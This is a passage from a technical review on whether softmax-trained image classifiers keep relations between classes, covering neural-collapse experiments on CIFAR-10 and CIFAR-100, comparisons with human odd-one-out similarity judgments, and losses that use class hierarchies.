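None of these later studies repeats the nine-loss comparison on a large vision transformer. Kornblith and colleagues suggested that larger datasets with more detailed labels might reduce the trade-off, because the training classes would include more of the distinctions that new tasks need.

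## Coarse and split labels on CIFAR-10

Ordinary labels mostly agree with the images, so it is hard to tell which of the two a network's features reflect. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels chosen to disagree with the natural classes.

The coarse version merges the ten classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The pairs follow from the order of the classes in the dataset, so they are more or less arbitrary. The split version has two labels for every class, 20 in total, and each image gets one of its class's two labels at random. Nothing in a photograph of an airplane therefore shows which airplane label it has.

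If the labels alone determined the features, a fully trained network would have five clusters in the coarse version and 20 in the split version. It would have ten in both versions if the images alone determined the features.

### Distances between the original classes

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained for 350 epochs. Yang and colleagues combined three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) with three strengths of weight decay (0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005). On the coarse labels, six of the nine combinations reached exactly zero training error and two more got below 0.5 percent. Only the highest learning rate with the strongest decay had a clearly higher error. The main results use a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

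For every pair of original classes i and j, they computed D_ij, the average squared distance between the features of an image from i and the features of an image from j. Expanding the square gives

D_ij = V_i + V_j + ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

where μ_i is the mean of original class i and V_i is the average squared distance of its images from that mean. For a class compared with itself, D_ii = 2V_i. If airplanes and dogs had merged completely, the distance between them would therefore equal the average of the distances within each. Anything above that is the squared distance between the two means.

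### Two clusters inside each label

Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each original class, even though the network was trained with only five labels. After training accuracy reached 100 percent, the features drew together into five clusters. The network had then collapsed by the usual measures of both variation and spacing.

But the collapse was incomplete. At the end of training, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs, and each of the five clusters contained two subclusters that matched the original classes. The subclusters remained when Yang and colleagues extended training to 1,000 epochs.

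The trace formula could easily have failed to detect this, because it excludes every direction in which the label means do not differ. The distance matrix includes all directions, and it confirms that the merged classes moved close together.

The pictures of subclusters also need careful interpretation. They come from t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions by keeping neighbours together. It adjusts to the local scale of the data, so a tiny gap can look as wide as a large one.

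The result held for DenseNet-121 and for randomly chosen pairs of classes, but not for VGG. In VGG, examples from the merged classes were about as close to each other as to examples from their own class, even early in training. Yang and colleagues don't know why. Part of the reason may be that VGG lacks the shortcuts that carry the output of earlier layers forward in ResNet and DenseNet.

### Recovering ten classes from five labels

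To find out how much of the original classes remained, Yang and colleagues ran what they call a cluster-and-linear-probe test:

1. Take the training features of one coarse label, such as airplane and dog, and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Split them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around their averages. Doing this for all five labels gives ten reconstructed labels.
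3. Train a linear probe on the original, unreduced features to predict the reconstructed labels.
4. Match the ten reconstructed labels to the ten real classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy, and score the probe on the CIFAR-10 test images.

The probe classified over 93 percent of the test images correctly, about as many as a probe trained on the true labels or a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start. If the features had contained only the coarse label, the probe could only have guessed between two classes and been right about 50 percent of the time.

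A probe for groups of whole labels could succeed on fully collapsed features, but this one could not have, because no probe can separate airplanes from dogs if their features are identical. The procedure did not use the true labels, only the features, the coarse labels and the knowledge that each coarse label covered two classes.

The final step may have been easier because it used test images, whose features collapse less than those of training images. But the clusters came entirely from training images, so the distinction must have remained in their features too.

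The strong reading of collapse, on which the features contain nothing except the label, is therefore false for these networks. In Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, a follow-up that includes Hu among its authors, the leftover structure even turned out to be useful. They trained teachers to sort CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into two arbitrary groups of classes, then divided each group into smaller "pseudo-subclasses" using the teacher's features. Students learned to predict these as well. The accuracies on the two-group task, in percent, for a ResNet-92 teacher and a ResNet-56 student were:

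| What the student learned from | CIFAR-10 in two groups | CIFAR-100 in two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities only | 95.75 | 72.87 |
| Clusters from t-SNE and k-means | 95.92 | 77.39 |
| Linear projections of the teacher's features | 96.71 | 79.91 |
| The true original classes | 97.17 | 86.42 |
| (The teacher itself) | 96.70 | 78.69 |

The projections beat plain distillation in all six combinations of dataset, teacher and student that Loo and colleagues tested. The t-SNE clusters made the student worse in two of the six. Loo and colleagues also found that, before looking for subclasses, it often helps to remove the directions that the teacher's final layer uses. Some of the useful structure must therefore lie in directions that don't affect the teacher's predictions.

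### When the merged classes are alike

Classes as different as airplanes and dogs are easy to separate, so Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five related classes. This time the network separated only some of the classes within a superclass. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters but separated both from the other invertebrates in their superclass. When Yang and colleagues merged the same 100 classes at random instead, the original classes were much better separated.

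Similar classes stay mixed within one label, so the features there still reflect which classes resemble each other. For the same reason, 93 percent is probably a favourable figure. A network that learns only "dog" may well keep less of the difference between two breeds than the coarse experiment suggests.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found signs of such a loss a year earlier. They trained a ResNet18 to tell four CIFAR-10 classes of objects from four classes of animals, saved it at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved version to recognise all eight classes. The more collapsed the version, the worse it did after fine-tuning. A small network trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits showed the same pattern, so the loss is not limited to natural groups. Hui and colleagues used fine-tuning because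 linear probes did much worse.

The two results are compatible, because accuracy after fine-tuning depends on more than the penultimate layer, and a network can lose some fine distinctions and keep others.

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet with only 2 to 64 labels. They made the labels by dividing images along the main directions of variation in a pretrained network's features, so the groups were broad but not arbitrary. With as few as eight labels, the networks' distances between images matched recordings from human and macaque visual cortex at least as well as after training on all 1,000 classes. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixels matched the recordings worse than untrained networks did. However, Mehta and Bonner used whichever layer matched best,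 so the result is only weak evidence about the penultimate layer.

### One class with two labels

The split experiment comes closer than the coarse one to testing the argument about cats and dogs, which is about relations between labels, because the coarse experiment is about differences inside a label. Two labels drawn from the same class are as similar as two labels can be. If training spaced all labels equally, the two airplane labels would end up as far from each other as either is from a truck label.

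At epoch 20, the features were gathering into ten clusters instead of 20, as one would expect from the gradients. Until the network can recognise individual photographs, it can do no better with an airplane than give each airplane label a probability of 0.5. An image with the first label is then pulled toward that label's weight vector and pushed away from the other's, both with strength 0.5. For an image with the second label, the forces are reversed. Half the airplanes have each label, so the forces cancel across the class. The labels can separate only once the network starts to memorise which photograph has which label.

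By the end of training, at epoch 350, the features had moved toward 20 clusters, but the two labels of each class were still closer to each other than to the rest. Yang and colleagues show this relation growing fainter across epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350. They published the distances as heatmaps without numbers, so it is unclear how much closer the pairs were at the end. They also report no 1,000-epoch run for the split labels, so the relation may continue to fade with longer training.

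This is good evidence that a network does not quickly lose every relation between its labels. It is weaker evidence about cats and dogs, which look different from the start and can be separated without memorising anything. Unlike any natural pair of classes, the two airplane labels were assigned at random, so their average features on new images would be the same, apart from sampling noise, whatever happened in training.

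The coarse experiment could also have tested relations between labels. Dogs shared a label with airplanes, and cats with ships. If dogs were still closer to cats than to ships, some of the natural relation would have survived even though the labels didn't reflect it. The distance matrix contains both distances, but Yang and colleagues discuss only the classes that share a label.

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, tracked natural relations between classes during training on ImageNet. They grouped the classes into broader categories using WordNet, the database of word meanings behind ImageNet's class hierarchy, and compared these categories with random groups of the same sizes as a control. Several kinds of network, including a vision transformer, got close to their final accuracy on the broad categories within the first few epochs and learned the specific classes later.

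Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes in feature space with those in WordNet. They conclude that the features reflect the hierarchy early in training and that the terminal phase removes these relations. This fits the fading in the split experiment. But "removes" may be too strong, given how much Yang and colleagues recovered from features that also looked collapsed.

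### Why the images matter first

To explain how classes with the same label can stay apart, Yang and colleagues proved a theorem about a much simpler network. The data come from four Gaussian clusters (round clouds of points) in d dimensions. The vectors from the origin to the cluster centres are at right angles and have length τ, and the noise has standard deviation κ in each dimension. Clusters 1 and 2 are labelled +1, and clusters 3 and 4 are labelled −1.

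The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden neurons' activations. Gradient descent trains only the weights into the hidden layer. The loss is −y f(x)/2, where y is the label and f(x) is the output. This loss approximates two-class cross-entropy while outputs are small. The theorem states that, under certain conditions and after a certain number of steps, the hidden features of two examples from cluster 1 are very probably much more similar than those of an example from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

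The mechanism is simple. Let a be the dot product of a neuron's weights with the centre of cluster 1. A neuron's activation for a small input z is z³/3, whose slope is z², and this makes each training step of size η change a by roughly

ητ²a²/8

The change in a is always positive, so a positive a grows faster and faster while a negative one shrinks toward zero. By the time a positive a has doubled, a negative one that started at the same size has shrunk by a third, and after cubing, the neuron with the positive a responds 27 times as strongly. The same holds for cluster 2. The weights start random, so about a quarter of the neurons begin with a positive value for cluster 1 and a negative one for cluster 2, and these come to respond mostly to cluster 1. Another quarter start with the opposite signs and come to respond mostly to cluster 2. Responding to either cluster helps predict the label,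 but nothing in training favors neurons that respond equally to both.

This is a better explanation of why the original classes appear early than of why they survive. The theorem covers a limited number of steps, during which the outputs stay small, so those steps end long before the terminal phase. The full proof also requires κ√d to be at most τ/64, where d is the number of dimensions. With Yang and colleagues' example values (κ = 1 and τ = d^0.52), d must be above 10^90.

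In simulations closer to practice, they trained small networks for 1,000 steps on eight clusters in 512 dimensions, merged into four labels. Clusters that shared a label stayed further apart when the data or the hidden layer had more dimensions, and weight decay made no difference. As with CIFAR-100, clusters that began close together were harder to tell apart after training.

Other losses can completely erase the differences between subclasses that share a label. *Supervised contrastive* losses directly pull together the features of images with the same label. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports that gradient descent on such a loss also learns these differences early, but later unlearns them.

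### How much the remaining variation matters

Whether the leftover structure is useful depends on how someone reads the features. Suppose the means of the five coarse labels form a regular simplex and are 10 apart, while the means of airplanes and dogs, which share a coarse label, are 0.2 apart. The cosine between the airplane and dog means is then about 0.9995, compared with about −0.25 for classes with different coarse labels. Someone who looks only at the cosines will conclude that airplanes and dogs are the same, but a linear probe can multiply the small difference between them by 50, making it as large as the distance between coarse labels.

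A search for the most similar images could still work, because it depends only on the order of the distances. If individual airplanes lie much less than 0.2 from their mean, the nearest neighbours of an airplane will be other airplanes, however small the gap is compared with 10. But the search would have to compare images within the label, because a rule that counts everything with a cosine above 0.9 as similar would return every dog along with the airplanes.

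The variation is often much larger than in this example. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the variance within classes in the networks of Papyan, Han and Donoho was about a ten-thousandth of the variance between classes on MNIST, but larger than the variance between classes on their subset of ImageNet. Hill and colleagues also found that their measure of variation did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Easy datasets and very long training are the main cases in which the structure may be so faint that only a probe can use it.

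Theory suggests that longer training would keep shrinking it. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, studied a three-layer network whose features depend on the input data. They proved that when the loss and its gradient are both small, the variation inside classes must also be small, with an upper bound that depends on the remaining loss and gradient. Training a real network stops before either reaches zero, so this result is compatible with the subclusters that Yang and colleagues found after 1,000 epochs.

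## Comparison with human similarity judgments

Most of the tests so far compare a network's features with labels. A more direct test is to ask people which things are alike and check whether a classifier's features match their answers, for example by keeping cats near dogs.

### The odd-one-out task

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, all with ordinary English names. Hebart and colleagues showed people three of these photographs at a time and asked which was least like the other two. By 2020 they had 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra.

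People disagree, so no network can match every answer. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and calculated that the best possible score is about 67.2 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, gave the same triplets to dozens of networks. They computed the cosine between the features of each pair of images, then treated the pair with the highest cosine as the most similar and the remaining image as the network's odd one out. For example, if the cosine is 0.5 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra and 0.1 for dog and candelabra, the odd one out is the candelabra.

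The network's choice depends only on the order of the three cosines. Cosines of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 would produce the same choice as more widely spread cosines in the same order, so the network could agree with people even if its classes were almost equally spaced. But if the three images sat exactly at three corners of a regular simplex, the cosines would be tied and the choice would be random. A score well above chance therefore rules out complete collapse on these images, but it doesn't show that the remaining differences are large.

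### The loss matters more than the architecture

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with softmax cross-entropy scored 50.9 percent, about halfway between chance and the ceiling. With label smoothing, it scored 45.8 percent. Both networks are among those Kornblith and colleagues had used to compare losses, and the table gives the scores of five of them in percent. The first column uses either the logits or the penultimate-layer features, whichever scored higher, and the second uses the features after a linear transformation learned from human answers.

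| Loss | Raw cosines | After transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| Dropout | 51.3 | 55.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| Logit penalty | 47.7 | 54.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 52.8 | 56.7 |

Architecture and size made little difference when the training was similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested 16 networks trained with plain softmax, from small MobileNets to the much larger NASNet-L. Their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.7 to 80.8 percent, but after the transformation they all scored between 55.0 and 56.1 percent on THINGS. Across all the networks in the study, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the raw THINGS score was only 0.10.

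The format of the task does not explain this. In a similar test with CIFAR-100 images, where two of the three images came from the same superclass and the third came from another, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. Better classifiers are better at recognising that two images belong to the same official category, but that does not make them agree with people about objects in general.

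These comparisons use only the last layers, which may understate how well some architectures match human judgments. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks matched human judgments best at their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images and text did so in their middle layers. That study used geometric shapes, so the best layer for photographs of objects may differ.

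### Logits and features change places

With plain softmax, the logits consistently matched human similarity judgments better than the penultimate-layer features did. After the learned transformation, the features nearly always matched them better than the logits.

The transformation is a square matrix W that multiplies each image's feature vector x, so the similarity of images i and j becomes (Wx_i) · (Wx_j). A softmax over the three similarities in a triplet gives the probability of each choice. Training adjusts W to make the human choices likely, with a penalty on large entries. To check that W generalised to new objects, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained it on about 433,000 triplets and tested it on about 54,000 that contained none of the same objects. The same matrices also improved agreement with two earlier datasets, in which people had arranged photographs on a screen by similarity.

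The final layer of a ResNet-50 ignores more than a thousand directions in the features. Cosines between the raw features are affected by all the variation in those directions, though most of that variation probably has little to do with what people consider similar.

Once W is fitted, the logits lose this advantage. Any linear map of the logits is also a linear map of the features, apart from a constant shift, so the features should do at least as well if there is enough data to fit W. The features did better even on new objects, which suggests that the final layer drops or shrinks some relations that people care about. The penultimate layer therefore contains these relations, but its raw distances don't show them well. This is a practical example of the earlier point that angles can change without loss of information.

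However, some of the score after transformation does not come from learning classes. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, reached 50.1 percent after the same procedure, only about six points below the softmax network's 56.0 percent. The network trained with squared error, which had by far the tightest classes in the comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, reached 49.9 percent. A linear transformation therefore recovered no more of these relations from that network than from the jigsaw network, even though it had been trained on a thousand kinds of object.

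Fitting a transformation also hides differences between networks. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared the distances between THINGS images in several networks. Before fitting, the correlation between one network's distances and another's was typically 0.2 to 0.5. Afterwards, the networks were much more alike. The transformed scores are therefore useful for finding out what a network's features contain, but not how the network itself arranges objects.

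### The awkward case of cosine softmax

Cosine softmax matched human similarity judgments better than any other loss in the table, although its features were the second worst among the nine losses for classifying new datasets. It also spaced its classes more evenly than plain softmax. If even spacing erased human-like relations, cosine softmax should have matched human judgments less closely.

This may be partly because the two tests need different information. The fine details that help with new datasets are not needed to judge that a car is more like a bus than a banana, and may even make that judgment harder. On triplets that depend on whether something is a vehicle, the cosine-softmax networks had the best raw scores of all the networks tested, including much larger ones.

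Cosine softmax may also have an unfair advantage, because both its training and the odd-one-out rule use cosines. Its lead over plain softmax shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.8 after the transformation. Tight classes alone cannot explain its success, because label smoothing also tightens classes and scored five points below plain softmax.

A later experiment shows directly that agreement with people can come at the expense of detail. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, applied two transformations to CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that learned to match photographs with their captions. The "naive" one only tries to match human answers. The other, called gLocal, also tries to keep images close to their original neighbours. These are the results, in percent:

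| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet images that keep their nearest neighbour | 100 | 12.2 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy on new tasks with five examples per class | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |

Both transformations match human similarity judgments equally well, but the naive one ruins the features for other uses. Human answers about random triplets mostly reflect broad categories, so a transformation can match them while scrambling all the finer distinctions.

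gLocal was less helpful for ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy from 49.3 to 59.2 percent when the task was to sort images into 13 broad groups, but lowered it from 48.0 to 44.8 percent on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classifiers may lack some of the concepts that people use to organise objects.

### Networks trained on captions or more classes

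CLIP ViT-L/14 scores lower than the softmax ResNet-50 before the transformation but higher after it. This pattern is common among image-text models, but the CLIP version of ResNet-50 is an exception, with a score of 52.8 percent before the transformation. After the transformation, nearly all the image-text models in the 2022 study reach 60 to 61 percent, compared with about 56 percent for the better ImageNet classifiers.

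CLIP is trained with a form of softmax cross-entropy, so avoiding that loss cannot be the reason. It learns to pick the caption that belongs with a photograph, rather than the right class from a fixed list. Captions for photographs of cats and dogs often share words, such as "pet" or "sofa", so the targets are related in a way that one-hot class labels are not.

A classifier trained without captions can also match the image-text models. ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained to sort about three billion images into about 30,000 classes, started at 53.9 percent and reached 61.2 percent. It used a sigmoid loss, so this result is not direct evidence about softmax. More classes do not always help. Training on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, raised the transformed score of a small vision transformer from 48.3 to 56.6 percent, but the score of a large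 one stayed at about 51 percent.

Ambiguous triplets do not account for the whole gap. On triplets where people almost always agreed, ImageNet classifiers still made a different choice 10 to 30 percent of the time, while the image-text models and ViT-G/14 almost never did.

### Broad categories and class boundaries

A random triplet from THINGS rarely contains two objects of nearly the same kind. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*, therefore collected a new dataset called Levels. It contains answers from 473 people about three types of triplet made from ImageNet photographs:

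- Broad: all three images come from different categories.
- Fine: all three come from the same category.
- Class boundary: two come from one category and the third from another.

Five people answered each triplet, and a network is right if it picks the majority's answer. A person matched the majority of the others 61.9 percent of the time on broad triplets, 65.9 percent on fine ones and 89.2 percent at class boundaries.

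ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, scored 36.1 percent on broad triplets, barely better than guessing. It scored 88.7 percent on triplets at class boundaries, where the larger ViT-L scored 93.7 percent.

This looks like neural collapse. If every class were a tight cluster and all clusters were equally far apart, a network would always be right when two images shared a class and would perform at chance when none did. But two other observations don't fit complete collapse. ViT-B scored 46.0 percent on fine triplets, so its features must still differ between images of the same class, in ways that partly match human judgments. It also placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. If classes were equally spaced, lizards would be no closer to one class than to another. Some of the disagreement on broad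 triplets therefore comes from relations that people don't share, rather than from missing relations.

The more worrying result for anyone who hopes to recover human-like relations is in the supplementary tables of the preprint version (2024). These are the scores on broad triplets, in percent, before and after three kinds of treatment:

| Network | Original | Linear transformation | Imitating an unaligned teacher | AligNet |
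|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (classifier) | 36.1 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L (classifier) | 35.5 | 41.8 | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP (image-text) | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

A linear transformation learned from THINGS raises SigLIP's agreement with human judgments above the level at which people agree with each other, but it hardly improves the classifiers' agreement. Either the classifiers' features contain little of the information people use to compare broad categories, or they contain it in a form that this transformation cannot extract. The transformation was learned with a penalty for departing from the original features, so a less constrained one might extract more.

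This can't all be attributed to softmax cross-entropy. The paper describes these classifiers' training only as supervised learning. In the 2022 study, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet scored 42.0 percent on THINGS with softmax and 38.3 percent with a sigmoid loss, both well below ResNet-50. That suggests that vision transformers, or their training recipes, have a separate problem with a dataset as small as ImageNet. On the broad triplets of Levels, an ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 46.5 percent.

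The AligNet study also scores a network's choices with dot products instead of cosines, and the 2022 study found that cosines nearly always agree better with people. But this difference cannot explain all of ViT-B's poor agreement with people, because ViT-B also did badly on a measure that ignores the lengths of the feature vectors. On 118 photographs that people had arranged by similarity, the rank correlation between ViT-B's similarities and people's was only 0.06.

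### How AligNet adds human relations

AligNet is a method for fine-tuning a network on simulated human judgments, because real ones are too expensive to collect for a million images. It has four steps:

1. Take a strong image-text model, SigLIP-So400m, and learn a linear transformation (with an added shift) that makes it answer THINGS triplets as people do. The targets are estimated probabilities for all three answers, so the model also learns how unsure people are. This teacher's score on THINGS rises from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.
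2. Use the transformed features to divide ImageNet into 500 clusters, then draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. Let the teacher assign probabilities to the three possible answers for each triplet.
4. Fine-tune all the weights of another network to match these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

Afterwards, every network, including the classifiers, scored above 65 percent on broad triplets. They could exceed people's score of 61.9 percent because the majority's answer is more predictable than any one person's. The correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times on these triplets rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

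Much of the classifiers' improvement came from the teacher model rather than from human judgments. ViT-B gained 20 points by imitating SigLIP without the human transformation, compared with about 32 with the full method. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a ViT-B from random weights on the AligNet triplets alone, and it did almost as well on THINGS as the pretrained networks. The high scores after fine-tuning therefore do not show that the original classifiers already contained the relations.

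The results do show that a network can keep these relations, such as cats and dogs both being animals, and still separate the classes. ViT-B's score at class boundaries rose from 88.7 to 94.0 percent at the same time.

The fine-tuned networks were also better at most other tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear classifier with one example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It improved for every network on four benchmarks whose test images come from different subclasses than the training images, such as dog breeds missing from the training set. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. However, the SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic renditions.

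### Are people the right standard?

The choice of training images also affects these scores, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the loss. Which dataset produces more human-like relations seems to depend on the test. Ecoset is about as large as ImageNet, but its 565 classes were meant to reflect human experience better. After the linear transformation, a ResNet-50 trained on Ecoset scored 50.6 percent on THINGS, about five points below the ImageNet version. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this is because ImageNet has more classes. On the broad triplets of Levels, however, three of the four architectures they compared scored higher when trained on Ecoset than on ImageNet.

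Two things also have no single degree of similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reviews the older psychology on this. Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity cannot be a distance, because people's judgments depend on context and are not symmetric. Cosines are symmetric, so they cannot match such judgments exactly. Nosofsky found in 1986 that distances can predict human judgments very well if the dimensions are weighted differently in different contexts. The learned transformations do something similar, but with one set of weights for every context.

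The triplets don't specify a context for judging similarity. The instructions for Levels allowed people to choose by meaning or by appearance, so grouping a green lizard with a leaf would not have been wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context, that judgments may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

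A high score on these tests is stronger evidence against the claim that softmax training erases the relations between classes than a low score is for it. A network whose similarities match human judgments far more often than chance must have kept some relations, whereas a low score could mean either that the network lost them or that it kept others, such as the resemblance between a lizard and a leaf.

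## Training with targets that say how classes relate

If training on one-hot labels makes a classifier lose the relations between classes, labels that encode those relations should restore them. Several groups have tried this by giving the network a tree of classes, in which cat and dog might both belong under "animal" and truck and ship under "vehicle". Whether such a tree restores anything depends on how much of it a network already learns from one-hot labels.

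### Networks that never saw the tree

In *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023), Kim, Parviainen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, on photographs of 555 kinds of North American bird (NABirds) and on three collections of plankton images. They represented each class by one vector, either its mean or its weight vector. For each class, they ranked the other classes twice, once by the distance between these vectors and once by the number of steps between the classes in a tree. Their score is the average rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

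Much of the agreement is present without training. Class means of the raw pixels scored 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on NABirds. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored 0.28 and 0.11, and one pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.38 and 0.26. Classes that are close in the tree tend to look alike, so a positive score after training is weak evidence that a network has learned the relations.

Kim and colleagues also tracked the score during training with ProxyDR, a loss that uses one-hot labels but computes probabilities from ratios of distances. The networks started from ImageNet weights and scored about 0.4 after one epoch. In a version whose scale factor adapted during training, the score for class means began to rise after 20 to 40 epochs and peaked near the end, around epoch 100. So training with one-hot labels does not always weaken the relations between classes. A form of cosine softmax usually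 scored lower than ProxyDR, perhaps because it pushes even similar classes apart, but Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The plain softmax classifier did worst on nearly all the measures of how well predictions and nearest neighbours followed the tree. But it was also less accurate than most of the others, and several of these measures depend strongly on accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues give a more direct figure for plain cross-entropy. With CIFAR-100's superclasses as the tree, the correlation between distance in the tree and distance between class means was 0.24. The correlation is low partly because only 200 of the 4,950 pairs of classes share a superclass. With that split, it means those pairs were closer than the rest by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, so the class means clearly reflected the superclasses even though the training labels didn't include them.

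### Soft targets for a four-class tree

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two ways to use a tree in training. The first replaces the one-hot target with a soft one. If C is the correct class, the target for class A is

y_A = exp(−β d(A, C)) / Σ_B exp(−β d(B, C))

where d(A, C) is the height of the lowest node above both classes, divided by the height of the whole tree. A large β makes the target nearly one-hot, and β = 0 makes it uniform.

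In the tree with cat and dog under "animal" and truck and ship under "vehicle", cat is at distance 0.5 from dog and 1 from truck and ship. With β = 4, the target for a photograph of a cat is 0.853 for cat, 0.115 for dog and 0.016 each for truck and ship. The loss is lowest when the cat logit is 2 above the dog logit and 4 above the truck and ship logits.

In the free-feature model, very light and equal penalties on the features and weight vectors then give a cosine of 0.2 between cat and dog and −0.6 between cat and either vehicle. The distance is 2 from cat to dog and about 2.8 from cat to truck or ship. One-hot targets would give a cosine of −1/3 for every pair.

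Soft targets from a tree can restore relations between classes, but without the penalties they determine only the logits, and an invertible linear map could still space the features equally. They also don't preserve variation within a class. Every cat has the same target, so in this model all cats still end up at one point.

### Charging more for distant mistakes

The second proposal, hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE), keeps the one-hot target and splits the prediction into steps. The probability of cat is the probability of "animal" times the probability of cat given "animal". If C_0 is the correct class, C_1 its parent, and so on up to the root, the loss is

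L = −Σ_l λ(C_l) log p(C_l | C_{l+1}), with λ(C_l) = exp(−α × depth of C_l)

Setting α to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α puts relatively more weight on the broad choices near the root.

Suppose a network gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.19 for dog and 0.01 for the two vehicles together. With α = 0.5, HXE is 0.084. Swapping the dog and vehicle probabilities raises HXE to 0.132 but leaves the ordinary loss unchanged.

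Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods with a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on 608 ImageNet classes (tieredImageNet-H) and on 1,010 species from iNaturalist'19. The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest node above both the predicted and correct classes. The last column gives the average severity over all images, with correct answers counted as zero.

| Dataset | Training | Top-1 error (%) | Severity per mistake | Severity per image |
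|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H | Cross-entropy | 31.58 | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| tieredImageNet-H | HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31 | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| tieredImageNet-H | HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24 | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| tieredImageNet-H | Soft targets, β = 30 | 31.72 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| tieredImageNet-H | Soft targets, β = 5 | 37.29 | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist'19 | Cross-entropy | 44.04 | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist'19 | HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01 | 2.33 | 1.03 |
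| iNaturalist'19 | HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06 | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| iNaturalist'19 | Soft targets, β = 30 | 44.00 | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist'19 | Soft targets, β = 10 | 55.54 | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The stronger settings make the average mistake less severe but cause many more mistakes, so the severity per image goes up. The mild settings give a small gain on iNaturalist'19 without lowering accuracy, and almost none on tieredImageNet-H.

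Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that the number of severe mistakes hardly changed in the settings that seemed to reduce average severity most. The average fell mostly because the networks made additional mild mistakes.

### Applying the tree after training

Karthik and colleagues also showed that the tree can be useful without any retraining. They took an ordinary cross-entropy network and ranked the classes by expected severity, which for class k is

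R_k = Σ_j C_kj p_j

where C_kj is the severity of confusing k with j. If the network gives truck 0.4 and cat and dog 0.3 each, truck is the most likely class, but its expected severity is 1.2, compared with 1.1 for cat. The method therefore answers "cat" or "dog". They proved that it never changes the top answer if one class has a probability above 0.5, so it mainly reorders the classes further down.

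*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, by Garg, Sani and Anand, compared this reordering with networks trained on the tree. On CIFAR-100, reordering cut the average severity of a plain network's top five classes from 2.24 to 1.11 and of its top twenty from 3.17 to 2.18, while the error stayed at about 22 percent. The paper's own method, which trains a classifier for each level of the tree and aligns related weight vectors, reached 1.10 and 2.17 with the same reordering.

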